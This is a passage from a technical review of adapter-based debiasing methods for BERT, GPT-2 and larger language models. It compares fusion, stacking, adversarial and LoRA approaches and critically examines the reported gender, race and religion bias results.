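The gender, race and religion adapters each reduce their target gap, and the gender adapter halves the gender gap. But the models become much worse at the task. Their correlation with human ratings falls from 0.78 to 0.66 with the gender adapter and to about 0.45 with the race and religion adapters. The race adapter also more than doubles the religion gap.

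Changing only how the task adapter is trained can have effects just as large. In another baseline, *MAFIA* uses no debiasing adapter but trains the task adapter with a form of dropout. The race gap falls to 0.02, lower than with the race adapter, but the religion gap rises to 0.12. The correlation stays at 0.75.

### Why a narrow range of scores looks fair

A model that gave every pair of sentences a rating of 3 would show no gap between men and women, but it would be useless. *MAFIA* points out this flaw in the measure and finds that its own debiased models behave in nearly this way, giving similar ratings to almost every pair.

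One of its examples compares "A train has crashed into a valley" with a sentence about a man or a woman flying a plane. Without debiasing, BERT rates the similarity at 1.25 for the man and 1.79 for the woman. With the gender adapter, the ratings are 3.16 and 3.19. The gap has almost vanished, but both ratings should be low because the sentences have little in common. Two sentences that both describe an aeroplane travelling from New York to Los Angeles get only 3.50 with the adapter, down from 4.09 without it.

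With the gender adapter, the gender gap falls by half, from 0.18 to 0.09, but the standard deviation of the ratings also falls by slightly more than half, from 0.48 to 0.22. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is 0.38 without the adapter and 0.40 with it, so bias has not fallen on this measure. The ratio rises from 0.19 to 0.42 for race and from 0.15 to 0.30 for religion. These figures are rough, since the ratings come from ordinary sentences and the gaps from the bias tests, but they remove the main reason to regard the smaller gaps as debiasing.

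Results for multilingual BERT support the same conclusion. Its gender adapter reduces the gender gap from 0.12 to 0.06, but it reduces the race gap (from 0.20 to 0.05) and the religion gap (from 0.22 to 0.06) by more. There is no obvious reason why swapping gendered words should help most with race and religion. The correlation with human ratings also falls from 0.80 to 0.25, so a general loss of sensitivity is a more likely explanation.

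To account for the trade-off, *MAFIA* proposes a score called "useful fairness". If ρ is the correlation with human ratings, the score is

Ψ = ρ × (1 − Δ),

and higher is better. (The published formula also contains a constant, which the paper sets to 1.) For gender, the model without a debiasing adapter scores 0.78 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.64, and the model with the gender adapter scores 0.66 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.60. The loss in accuracy therefore outweighs the smaller gap. Averaged over the three kinds of bias, the scores are 0.69 without debiasing and 0.60, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39 with the gender, race, religion and profession adapters.

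Useful fairness penalises a model that gives nearly random or constant ratings, but it can still be raised by simply narrowing the range of the ratings. Suppose a developer moves each of the original model's ratings halfway towards their average. The correlation stays at 0.78, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the ratings. The gender gap halves to 0.09, so useful fairness rises from 0.64 to 0.78 × 0.91 = 0.71, although the model still ranks the sentences in the same order. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the ratings would avoid this problem.

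The toxicity experiment offers a check, because its measures depend only on how the model ranks comments. One measure mixes harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that don't. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it falls if the model treats the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Averaged over groups, it is 0.86 without debiasing, 0.86 with the gender adapter and 0.85 with the race or religion adapter. Another measure mixes toxic comments that mention a group with harmless comments that don't. It falls from 0.92 to 0.88 with the gender adapter and to 0.91 with each of the others. No single debiasing adapter improved either average, although the averages could hide a gain for the group an adapter was meant to help. *MAFIA*'s fused adapters, which combine several kinds of debiasing,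 did better on both tasks.

### A possible case of too little training

*MAFIA* links the poor similarity results to the damage its adapters do to BERT's language modelling. The results don't fit that explanation well, because the gender adapter does by far the most damage yet has the best correlation of the four. The race and religion adapters do much less damage but have correlations of about 0.45.

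Another possible explanation is that the task adapter was undertrained. *MAFIA* trains on the 5,749 examples in STS-B for ten passes in batches of 512, so the task adapter gets only about 120 updates. Lauscher and colleagues used 360 to 720 updates on the same dataset and trained all the weights. Both studies set the learning rate to 0.00002, which is typical for full fine-tuning but low for adapters. When Xie and Lukasiewicz searched for the best rate for gender debiasing, they chose one ten times as high for adapters as for full fine-tuning.

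The type of optimiser *MAFIA* uses typically changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per update. The learning rate also rises at the start of training and then falls, so a weight can move by only about 0.001 over 120 updates. A task adapter that starts close to zero would still have little effect at the end of training.

Undertraining is an inference from these settings. The paper does not report it, but the other baselines support it. Without a debiasing adapter, RoBERTa reaches a correlation of only 0.39 and XLM-R 0.20, both far below what such models normally achieve. *AdapterBias* lists results for BERT Large in which ordinary adapters reach 0.873 on STS-B, almost the same as full fine-tuning at 0.876.

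If this explanation is right, *MAFIA*'s figures mostly measure how a debiasing adapter affects the early stages of learning a task. Longer training might restore the normal range of ratings, and might also restore the gap between men and women. Repeating the experiment with a few thousand updates and a higher learning rate would show whether the debiasing effect lasts.

### Whether the task adapter learns the bias again

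Freezing the debiasing adapter prevents task training from overwriting it, but the task adapter can still learn bias from the task data. For example, if gender helps predict occupation, the task adapter can reduce its loss by amplifying any gender difference that remains after the debiasing adapter.

Researchers can look for gender information in a trained model with a probe. They freeze the model, collect the vectors it produces for many texts, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the writer's or subject's gender from those vectors. They usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on women and its accuracy on men. If 80% of the texts are by men, a probe that always predicts "man" has 80% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, which is the chance level.

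Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, applied this test to task adapters. One task was predicting occupations from biographies, and the other was mention detection, a classification task on tweets. They removed explicit signs of gender from the texts, so the probe had to rely on indirect cues. They also tested a version of BERT that they describe as already debiased for gender.

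| Model and task training | Biographies, task accuracy | Biographies, gender recovered | Tweets, task accuracy | Tweets, gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights trained | 84.6 | 67.3 | 93.6 | 69.6 |
| BERT, frozen with a task adapter | 84.3 | 67.0 | 92.4 | 70.7 |
| "Debiased" BERT, frozen with a task adapter | 84.1 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 73.7 |

On biographies, starting from the debiased model lowers the probe's balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, but the accuracy remains well above chance. On tweets, the probe recovers gender more accurately from the debiased model than from ordinary BERT. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that developers need to debias during task training even when they start from a debiased model.

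That conclusion may be right, but this version of BERT is a poor test of it. They credit the model to Wu and colleagues, whose paper does not deal with gender bias. Its method generates new natural language inference examples and removes those in which superficial features such as particular words or sentence length predict the label. This would affect a gendered word only if the word predicted an inference label. The "debiased" model is therefore better described as BERT trained on cleaner inference data, and there is little reason to expect it to contain less information about gender.

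The comparison between the two ordinary BERT models is more useful, because they correspond to set-ups A and E. Training only a task adapter instead of all the weights changed the probe's result by 0.3 points on biographies and 1.1 points on tweets, which gives no sign that freezing the base keeps gender out of the model's vectors. With RoBERTa, training only a task adapter made one attribute, the tweet author's age group, much easier to recover. The probe's balanced accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 22.7% after full fine-tuning and 20% by chance. These adapters were large, however, with bottleneck sizes of 384 for biographies and 768 for tweets, compared with 48 in ADELE.

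A probe shows that a model's vectors contain information about gender, but not that the model uses it to make decisions. A model needs this information to interpret pronouns correctly, and can use it for that purpose without treating a female surgeon differently from a male one. On biographies, a probe accuracy of 50% may not be a reasonable target. Most nurses in the data are women, so any vector that reveals the occupation also reveals something about gender.

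Masoudian and colleagues removed much more of the information by adding a penalty to the task adapter's training for the distance between each text's vector and the average vector for its class. This pulls the vectors for all nurses' biographies towards the same point, so they differ less between men and women. The method needs no gender labels. The probe's result falls from 67.0% to 59.2% on biographies and from 70.7% to 54.4% on tweets, while task accuracy falls by 0.3 and 1.1 points. The same penalty could be used to train a task adapter on top of a frozen ADELE adapter.

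### Removing gender before or during task training

Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, compare debiasing before task training with debiasing during it. They use photographs of faces and a frozen image model with 87 million weights. They adapt the model with LoRA, which adds a small trainable change to some of its weight matrices. In their scenario, a developer has the task labels, a compliance officer has the gender labels, and the two can exchange only the trained LoRA modules.

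The "unlearning" method resembles set-up D. The compliance officer trains a module to recognise gender and subtracts it from the base model, and the developer then trains a task module on the result. In the joint method, the officer and developer take turns training. The officer trains a module to make gender harder to predict, and the developer trains a task module with the officer's module in place. A third method trains the task module with a penalty meant to keep it unrelated to a separate gender module, which is not part of the final model.

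The table shows results for two of the four tasks, averaged over three runs. For age, the gap is the difference between the shares of men and women that the model classifies as over 40. For baldness, it is the difference between the shares of bald men and bald women that the model recognises as bald. Precision is the share of people labelled bald by the model who are bald.

| Method | Age, accuracy | Age, gender gap | Baldness, precision | Baldness, gender gap |
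|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.897 | 0.204 | 0.575 | 0.433 |
| Unlearning, then the task | 0.891 | 0.209 | 0.569 | 0.429 |
| Joint training | 0.872 | 0.181 | 0.304 | 0.025 |
| Task training with a penalty | 0.899 | 0.207 | 0.605 | 0.017 |

Unlearning first did not beat joint training. It left both gaps almost unchanged, and Kamalaruban and colleagues report "no clear benefit" overall. Joint training reduced both gaps but made the model worse at the tasks. In the baldness task, 70% of the people it labelled bald were not bald. The penalty worked best overall, though most of its advantage came from the baldness task, where the gap without debiasing varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.181).

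It is also unclear why the penalty works. The printed formula is smallest when the product of the task and gender matrices is the identity matrix, which would align the two modules. Keeping them unrelated would require a product of zero. The formula may be a misprint, or the improvement may have a different cause.

In the unlearning experiment, removing a bias from the base beforehand did not stop the task module from producing it again, so set-up D may have the same problem. But subtracting a gender classifier is much cruder than training an adapter on millions of gender-swapped sentences, so the unlearning result is only weak evidence about set-up D.

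## Combining several debiasing adapters in one task model

To reduce gender, racial and religious bias together, a developer needs a way to combine several debiasing adapters. Researchers have tried stacking, which puts the adapters one after another in each layer, and fusion, which runs them side by side and mixes their outputs.

### Stacking and the order of the adapters

With a gender adapter A₁ and a race adapter A₂, a stacked layer computes

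T(A₂(A₁(B(v)))),

where B is the original BERT layer and T is the task adapter. Stacking adds no weights beyond the adapters themselves, and task training can again be limited to T and the output layer. However, A₂ learned to correct signals that come straight from the base model, and in the stack it receives signals that A₁ has already changed.

Holtermann and colleagues stacked a debiasing adapter with an argumentation adapter, trained separately on text from online debates, and found that the order affected bias. They measured bias by comparing how predictable prejudiced sentences about Muslims were to the language model with how predictable the same sentences were when they were about Christians. BERT's bias fell to a statistically non-significant level in three of four set-ups with the debiasing adapter first, but in only one with the argumentation adapter first. GPT-2, which they tested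 for prejudice against queer people, also did better with the debiasing adapter first. They suggest that an adapter works best when its input comes directly from the layer it was trained on. These counts are only a rough guide, because a small change can make a significant result non-significant.

Another objection to stacking, raised in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, is that each adapter depends on the ones below it. A task adapter trained on top of a gender adapter has only received that adapter's output, so a developer who later removes the gender adapter may have to retrain the task adapter. This is a problem if debiasing should apply only to some inputs. In the paper's example, a search engine should ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but may need it for "earliest pregnancy symptoms".

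### How fusion mixes the adapters

Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues developed fusion in *AdapterFusion* (2020) to share knowledge between ordinary tasks. They first train each adapter separately, then freeze the base model and all the adapters and train a fusion layer that sets how much of each adapter's output to use for each token.

Let r be the output of the feed-forward part for one token, and zₙ the output of adapter n. The fusion layer has three trained matrices, Q, K and V, and works in three steps:

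1. It gives each adapter a score, sₙ = (Q r) · (K zₙ).
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, wₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σ exp(sₘ), where the sum covers all the adapters.
3. It outputs the weighted sum Σ wₙ V zₙ.

If four adapters have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The scores depend on r, so the mixture can differ between "imam" and "nurse", or between two uses of "nurse".

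Because the weights add up to 1, fusion averages the adapters' corrections, whereas stacking adds them. Each adapter's output is r plus a correction cₙ. Pfeiffer and colleagues initialise V to be almost the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so at the start of training the fusion layer's output is approximately

r + Σ wₙ cₙ.

With four equally weighted adapters, each correction has a quarter of its original strength. Training can change V to restore some of that strength, but only if that reduces the loss.

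Fusion also adds many weights. For BERT Base, the three matrices in each of the 12 layers contain

12 × 3 × 768² = 21,233,664 weights,

which is about 19% of the model and 24 times as many as in a task adapter with a bottleneck size of 48. *I2I* (2023), which deals with sharing knowledge between adapters, gives a range of 20–40% of the base model for one task's fusion layer.

Fusion weights can improve a model without any debiasing. Pfeiffer and colleagues report an average accuracy over 16 ordinary language tasks of 77.3 for fused adapters, 76.1 for single adapters and 75.5 for full fine-tuning. Most of the gain over single adapters comes from three small datasets, where accuracy rises by five or six points. Fusion makes no difference on the large inference dataset MNLI. The fused adapters contained knowledge from related tasks, which explains part of the gain, but researchers studying fused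 debiasing adapters still have to separate the effect of debiasing from that of the fusion layer.

### *MAFIA*'s fused model

*MAFIA* fuses its gender, race, religion and profession adapters and stacks a task adapter on top. The base model and the four debiasing adapters stay frozen, while the fusion layer, the task adapter and the output layer are trained on the task's labelled examples. The loss has no term for fairness, so the fusion layer learns whichever mixture of the four adapters best predicts the labels.

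The table shows results for BERT on STS-B, the sentence similarity task. Each gap is the average difference in ratings between versions of a sentence that mention different groups, so lower is better.

| Debiasing adapters | Correlation with human ratings | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| One, trained on all four kinds of swaps | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
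| Gender and race, fused | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Gender and profession, fused | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Religion and profession, fused | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Gender, race and profession, fused | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| All four, fused | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The full combination reduces the average gap from 0.11 to 0.07 and raises the correlation from 0.78 to 0.84. It also avoids the main fault of the single adapters, which gave almost every pair of sentences a similar rating. In *MAFIA*'s example of a train crash and a person flying a plane, the fused model rates the similarity at 1.35 for a man and 1.45 for a woman, compared with 1.25 and 1.79 without debiasing. The two sentences about the same flight get 4.19, so the model can still give similar sentences a high rating.

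*MAFIA* attributes the improvement to "synergy" between the kinds of bias, but its own tests of smaller combinations give little support to that explanation. Of the 11 fused BERT models, seven have a larger average gap than BERT without debiasing, including all four that combine three adapters. Adding the race adapter to the gender and profession adapters raises the gender gap from 0.10 to 0.32, and then adding the religion adapter lowers it to 0.12. It is hard to think of a relationship between these biases that would produce this pattern.

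Including the adapter for a given bias also seems to have very little effect on that bias. The gender gap averages 0.23 over the seven fused models that contain the gender adapter and 0.24 over the four that don't. The race gap is somewhat smaller with the race adapter (0.10 against 0.13), but the religion gap is larger with the religion adapter (0.10 against 0.08). *MAFIA* reports one value for each combination and no variation between runs, so chance may explain many of the differences, possibly including the good result for the model that combines all four adapters.

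Multilingual BERT gives similarly mixed results. Fusing all four adapters halves its average gap, from 0.18 to 0.09. Fusing only race and religion roughly doubles the two gaps those adapters were meant to reduce, from 0.20 to 0.39 for race and from 0.22 to 0.44 for religion.

The correlation with human ratings, by contrast, hardly depends on which adapters BERT combines. It is between 0.81 and 0.86 in all 11 fused models, but at most 0.71 with a single debiasing adapter. The likely reason is the fusion layer, which all 11 models share. *MAFIA*'s short training was probably not enough for a small task adapter alone, but the fusion layer adds 21 million trainable weights, and its output passes on at full strength from the start, so small changes to its weights can have an immediate effect.

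A fair control would fuse four adapters trained on the same text without swapped words. If that model also reached a correlation of about 0.84, the accuracy gain would not come from debiasing. Comparing its gaps with those of the fused debiasing adapters over several runs would show how much the swapped words affect the gaps.

The results for XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, also show that the "useful fairness" score can rise even when one of the gaps widens. Fusion raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.72 and slightly reduces the race and religion gaps, but the gender gap grows from 0.11 to 0.46. Useful fairness still rises from 0.18 to 0.57 because the higher correlation outweighs the larger gap. The original XLM-R had barely learned the task, so its small gap was not evidence of fairness. Even so, a gap of 0.46 on a five-point scale is a poor result for a model with a gender debiasing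 adapter. *MAFIA* suggests that XLM-R had little gender bias to begin with and that the adapter narrowed its knowledge to the style of Wikipedia.

On toxicity classification, which uses comments from the Jigsaw competition, the gains are small:

| BERT on Jigsaw | Toxic comments against harmless ones that mention a group | Toxic comments that mention a group against harmless ones | Overall score |
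|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing adapter | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| All four adapters, fused | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The first two columns are the same ranking measures as for the single adapters. The first measures the tendency to flag harmless comments such as "I am a gay man", which was the problem the competition addressed, and its score doesn't change. The improvement is in recognising toxic comments about a group.

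*MAFIA* also cites a 1.3% improvement on comments that mention mental illness as evidence that fusion helps with unfamiliar biases, since none of its adapters covers mental illness. But the model improves on all nine groups tested, by 1.3% to 3.9%. The fusion layer's extra weights could have made the model a better classifier in general, which would produce the same result.

### Adapters trained to hide gender, race or age

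*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* uses fusion with a different kind of debiasing adapter. Its method, DAM, trains the adapter to make a label, such as the gender of the person described, hard to predict. It therefore needs examples with that label, and it does not use masked language modelling or swapped words.

Training is adversarial: it sets the adapter against a small classifier that predicts gender from the model's output vector. Training updates the classifier's weights to reduce its prediction loss, but reverses the sign of the gradient before passing it to the adapter. The adapter therefore changes to increase the classifier's loss, which removes information about gender.

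DAM trains its parts in this order, with the base model frozen throughout:

1. Train a task adapter on the task alone.
2. Train one debiasing adapter for each protected attribute, without using the task loss.
3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer on the sum of the task loss and the adversarial losses.

The task adapter sits beside the debiasing adapters instead of on top of them, so a developer can remove the debiasing adapters and the fusion layer, and the task adapter still works as it did after the first step. This isn't true of *MAFIA*'s task adapter, because it learns from the output of the fusion layer. In both methods, adding another debiasing adapter requires retraining the fusion layer for each task.

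The study compares DAM with full fine-tuning with the same debiasing aim. The next table gives averages over three runs for BERT Base. "Recovered" is the balanced accuracy of a probe on the finished model's vectors, where 50% is chance. The race labels are estimated from each tweet's dialect.

| Model | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gender recovered | Hate speech, accuracy | Hate speech, race recovered |
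|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no debiasing | 85.07 | 67.15 | 84.83 | 95.87 |
| Full fine-tuning with debiasing | 84.21 | 58.35 ± 1.1 | 84.15 | 72.95 ± 0.8 |
| One adapter, no debiasing | 84.84 | 67.80 | 82.25 | 95.89 |
| One adapter with debiasing | 84.40 | 60.94 ± 0.4 | 83.30 | 77.97 ± 2.0 |
| DAM | 84.86 | 58.93 ± 0.2 | 84.76 | 73.54 ± 0.4 |

DAM and full fine-tuning with debiasing perform almost equally well. DAM is about 0.6 points more accurate on both tasks, while full fine-tuning leaves about 0.6 points less information about gender or race. This second difference is smaller than the variation between runs of full fine-tuning. Both methods leave much of this information intact, especially on hate speech, where a classifier can still predict the race label with more than 70% accuracy.

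DAM also removes more information than a single adapter trained on the task and debiasing together, particularly on hate speech. Again, the fusion layer could account for much of this, because it is also trained on the adversarial loss and its own matrices could be removing the information. In the trained models, its weights are close to 1 for the task adapter and only slightly above 0 for the debiasing adapters, though a small weight can still matter if the adapter's output is large. Replacing the trained debiasing adapters with untrained ones would show how much they contribute.

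DAM has its clearest advantage over full fine-tuning when the model has to hide two attributes. The task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and the attributes are the author's gender and age group. Chance accuracy is 50% for gender and 20% for age group.

| BERT Base on tweets | Task accuracy | Gender recovered | Age recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no debiasing | 92.17 | 71.10 | 42.29 |
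| Full fine-tuning, debiased for both | 92.39 | 51.96 | 27.43 ± 5.4 |
| One adapter, debiased for both | 89.91 | 52.92 | 21.79 ± 0.2 |
| DAM, debiased for both | 92.44 | 51.58 | 21.95 ± 0.5 |

With full fine-tuning, debiasing for age alone lowers the age result to 21.89, but debiasing for both attributes leaves it at 27.43, which the paper describes as forgetting. The BERT Base result is uncertain because it varies widely between runs, but a much smaller version of BERT shows the same pattern with little variation. In that model, full fine-tuning for both attributes leaves gender at 59.1 and age at 24.9, compared with 53.3 and 21.9 for DAM.

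These results are the best direct evidence that adapters can match full fine-tuning when both debias during task training, but they don't show that adapters trained by masked language modelling would do as well. Training penalises DAM's fusion layer for any gender information it passes on, whereas *MAFIA*'s can leave bias in place if that helps with the task. DAM also requires protected labels for the task's texts, and a developer can't train its adapters once on Wikipedia and reuse them for every task. The study measures only the information left in the vectors, and acknowledges that hiding gender does not guarantee equal treatment of men and women.

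*Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (2024) presents a method that lets developers set the strength of debiasing, from none to full, each time they use the model, without training a separate module for each strength. The paper reports that the method performs tasks better than comparable methods while retaining less information about the protected attributes.

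### Rating arguments and answering questions

Holtermann and colleagues also used fusion on a downstream task, predicting how people will rate the quality of an argument. They combined a debiasing adapter with an argumentation adapter and trained a new task adapter on top. The table shows correlations with human ratings for BERT, averaged over 50 runs. All the models have a task adapter.

| Adapters below the task adapter | IBM arguments | Community questions and answers | Online debates | Restaurant reviews |
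|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.663 | 0.465 | 0.560 |
| Debiasing only | 0.531 | 0.653 | 0.479 | 0.560 |
| Debiasing and argumentation, stacked | 0.528 | 0.663 | 0.485 | 0.528 |
| Debiasing and argumentation, fused | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.487 | 0.569 |

Debiasing does little harm to accuracy here and sometimes improves it slightly. Fusion gives the best result on the three small datasets, which have between 700 and 1,109 training arguments, but the worst on the IBM dataset, which has 20,974. GPT-2 follows the same pattern. Fusion also helped most on small datasets in ordinary tasks, so the gains here may not come from fairer language. The researchers did not measure bias again after task training, so the experiment can't show whether either arrangement preserves the debiasing.

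*Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) fuses adapters for multiple-choice question answering. It uses BBQ, a test with two types of question. In ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose an option such as "unknown" instead of relying on a stereotype. In the other questions, the text makes the answer clear.

They start with DeBERTa-V3-Large, a more recent relative of BERT, and fine-tune it on reading comprehension questions from exams. They then freeze it and train five adapters, for age, gender, disability, religion and socioeconomic status, on 500 BBQ questions each. Finally, they train a fusion layer on all 2,500 questions. For ambiguous questions, the loss trains the model to choose the "unknown" answer and assign equal probability to the remaining answers. Unlike ADELE, these adapters therefore learn debiasing and the task together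 from labelled answers.

The averages below, over nine kinds of bias, can be calculated from the published results. BMBI is an earlier debiasing method for question answering.

| DeBERTa-V3-Large on BBQ | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| BMBI | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning on BBQ | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Single adapter | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Five adapters, fused | 0.98 | 0.98 |

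The fused model is far better than BMBI on ambiguous questions. It also does well on kinds of bias that none of its adapters covers, such as nationality (0.96) and sexual orientation (1.00). But the correct answer to every ambiguous question is "unknown", whichever group it mentions. The adapters can learn to detect that the text lacks the necessary information, and this skill carries over to new groups without removing any stereotypes from the model. High accuracy on clear questions shows that the model doesn't answer "unknown" every time, so the skill is useful for question answering. It may not help on a task where the model can't decline to answer.

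The comparison with full fine-tuning is not informative because the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy of 0.32 is slightly below chance on BBQ, which offers three answers. This suggests that the training failed. Rani and colleagues also tried fusing three adapters instead of five, and accuracy barely changed. The fused models did much better than the single adapter, which has no fusion layer, so having several bias-specific adapters may matter less than having the layer that mixes them.

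Researchers working with larger models can also merge adapters' weights, which requires no fusion layer. According to *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026), merging LoRA modules directly into the base model often works poorly because different tasks change the weights in conflicting ways. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) merges a domain adapter with a question-answering adapter for reports on well drilling, which helps Llama-3.1-8B slightly but does not help Qwen2.5-7B. Although the study does not address bias, it includes a useful control. For every mixture, it also tests each adapter alone at the strength it has in that mixture, which separates the effect of combining two adapters from the effect of weakening one. The same test on *MAFIA*'s adapters would show whether the race and religion adapters help the gender adapter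 or only reduce its strength.

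## The same recipe in text-generating models

Most AI systems that people now use write text, and their models learn to predict the next word instead of a hidden one. Researchers have also tried swapped text and small sets of added weights on these models. They began with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and later moved to models with billions of weights.

### What next-word prediction changes

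For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the training loss of a next-word model is

−(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

This loss covers every token, whereas BERT's covers only the 15% selected for prediction. But the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a swapped word affects the loss only at its own position and later ones.

The position of the swapped word therefore matters. From "She is a doctor", the model learns to predict "doctor" after "She is a", but not which pronoun to predict after "doctor", because the pronoun comes first. It can learn that from a sentence such as "The doctor said that she was late". BERT can learn both predictions from either sentence.

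With text-generating models, developers often describe the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leave the weights unchanged. There is then no task training that could overwrite a debiasing adapter, so fairness forgetting cannot occur.

### Low-rank adapters

For large models, most researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of the bottleneck adapters in ADELE. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction to its output. For an input vector x, the result is

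W x + (α/r) · B A x.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank r is 16, A compresses x to 16 numbers and B expands them to 4,096. Together, A and B have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the number in W. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did without the adapter.

The rank limits the correction much as the bottleneck size does in ADELE. But a bottleneck adapter is an extra step in the layer, with a non-linear function between its two matrices. LoRA has no such function, so a developer can add the product B A to W after training, and the merged model has the same size and speed as the original. LoRA can also change the attention matrices, which control how much each token draws on the others, whereas ADELE's adapters act only after the feed-forward part.

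### GPT-2 and gender

Xie and Lukasiewicz repeated their BERT experiments on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. They used the same balanced Wikipedia sentences and bottleneck adapters of the same size. The table gives averages over five runs.

| GPT-2, gender | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.87 | 62.65 | 29.7 | 91.01 |
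| Full fine-tuning for debiasing | 55.88 ± 1.27 | 61.88 ± 0.55 | 81.8 | 90.24 |
| Prompt tuning | 54.12 ± 1.14 | 61.30 ± 0.43 | 30.6 | 91.37 |
| Debiasing adapter | 52.29 ± 1.13 | 60.33 ± 0.46 | 35.3 | 90.87 |

The adapter again reduces bias more than full fine-tuning on both benchmarks, but the StereoSet improvement is smaller than in BERT (2.3 points instead of 4.2).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A value of 30 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Full fine-tuning nearly triples perplexity, yet the language modelling score falls by less than a point. That score only measures whether the model prefers a sensible word to a meaningless one, so it is a poor check for damage to a text generator. The adapter does much less harm but still raises perplexity by 19%, whereas BERT's adapter slightly improved the corresponding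 measure.

Prompt tuning, which trains only 12,288 weights here, did not improve BERT's CrowS-Pairs score but worked fairly well on GPT-2. The GPT-2 result may not hold for larger models. *PRIDE* (2025) reports that prompt tuning on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B shifted average bias scores for gender-identity terms by at most 9 points, compared with nearly 40 for LoRA.

Debiasing did not noticeably damage GPT-2's factual knowledge. With the adapter, the model ranked the right word among its top ten predictions slightly more often on all four fact-completion tests. On T-REx, for example, the rate rose from 31.1% to 32.6%. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the improvement to the extra training on Wikipedia.

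For race and religion, full fine-tuning comes closer to 50 in three of four comparisons:

| GPT-2 | Race, CrowS-Pairs | Race, StereoSet | Religion, CrowS-Pairs | Religion, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.69 | 58.90 | 62.86 | 63.26 |
| Full fine-tuning for debiasing | 60.04 ± 0.48 | 56.68 ± 0.37 | 54.86 ± 1.29 | 64.36 ± 0.81 |
| Debiasing adapter | 61.28 ± 1.27 | 57.77 ± 0.44 | 62.10 ± 2.72 | 62.05 ± 0.66 |

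In Xie and Lukasiewicz's pronoun experiment, GPT-2 was about three points less accurate with an adapter than with full fine-tuning (60.3 against 63.4). The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was below one point with both methods.

### Longer training examples reverse the result

GPT-2 was trained on long passages of web text, not single sentences. Xie and Lukasiewicz therefore also joined the Wikipedia sentences into examples of 1,024 tokens, and then tried examples of the same length from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They ran each set-up once.

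| Training text | CrowS-Pairs, full fine-tuning | CrowS-Pairs, adapter | Perplexity, full fine-tuning | Perplexity, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, single sentences | 56.87 | 51.15 | 80.5 | 34.9 |
| Wikipedia, 1,024 tokens | 56.49 | 59.92 | 56.5 | 34.5 |
| OpenWebText, 1,024 tokens | 55.73 | 56.87 | 38.3 | 33.1 |

With long Wikipedia examples, the adapter model scores 59.92 on CrowS-Pairs, which is worse than both the original GPT-2 (56.87) and the fully fine-tuned model. On StereoSet it scores 62.31, almost the same as the original GPT-2.

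Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect the cause is that the loss averages over all the tokens in an example. A swapped word near the end of a long example affects few later predictions, so it contributes little to the average. This can't be the whole explanation. Their sentences average about 107 tokens, so a long example holds about ten of them and roughly ten times as many swapped words, which offsets the averaging. Longer examples also mean fewer updates if the batch size stays the same. But either effect would only weaken the debiasing and leave the score near 56.87, so neither explains why the model chose the stereotype in eight more of the 262 pairs than the original did.

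More runs would show whether the reversal is real. If it is, the adapter's advantage in GPT-2 depends on training with short examples. Much of the damage from full fine-tuning also seems to depend on the training text, since the fully fine-tuned model's perplexity falls from 80.5 to 38.3 when the examples resemble GPT-2's original training data.

### Larger models and a control without debiasing

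In *A Trip Towards Fairness*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2023) applied the recipe to models with billions of weights. They trained LoRA on the attention matrices with next-word prediction, using sentences that people had edited to change the gender, ethnicity or age mentioned. The effect was small. LLaMA 7B's StereoSet score fell from 65.66 to 65.10, while its perplexity rose from 153 to 244. Their best result, for OPT, was a gain of 4.12 points on a rescaled score, or about two points on the usual scale.

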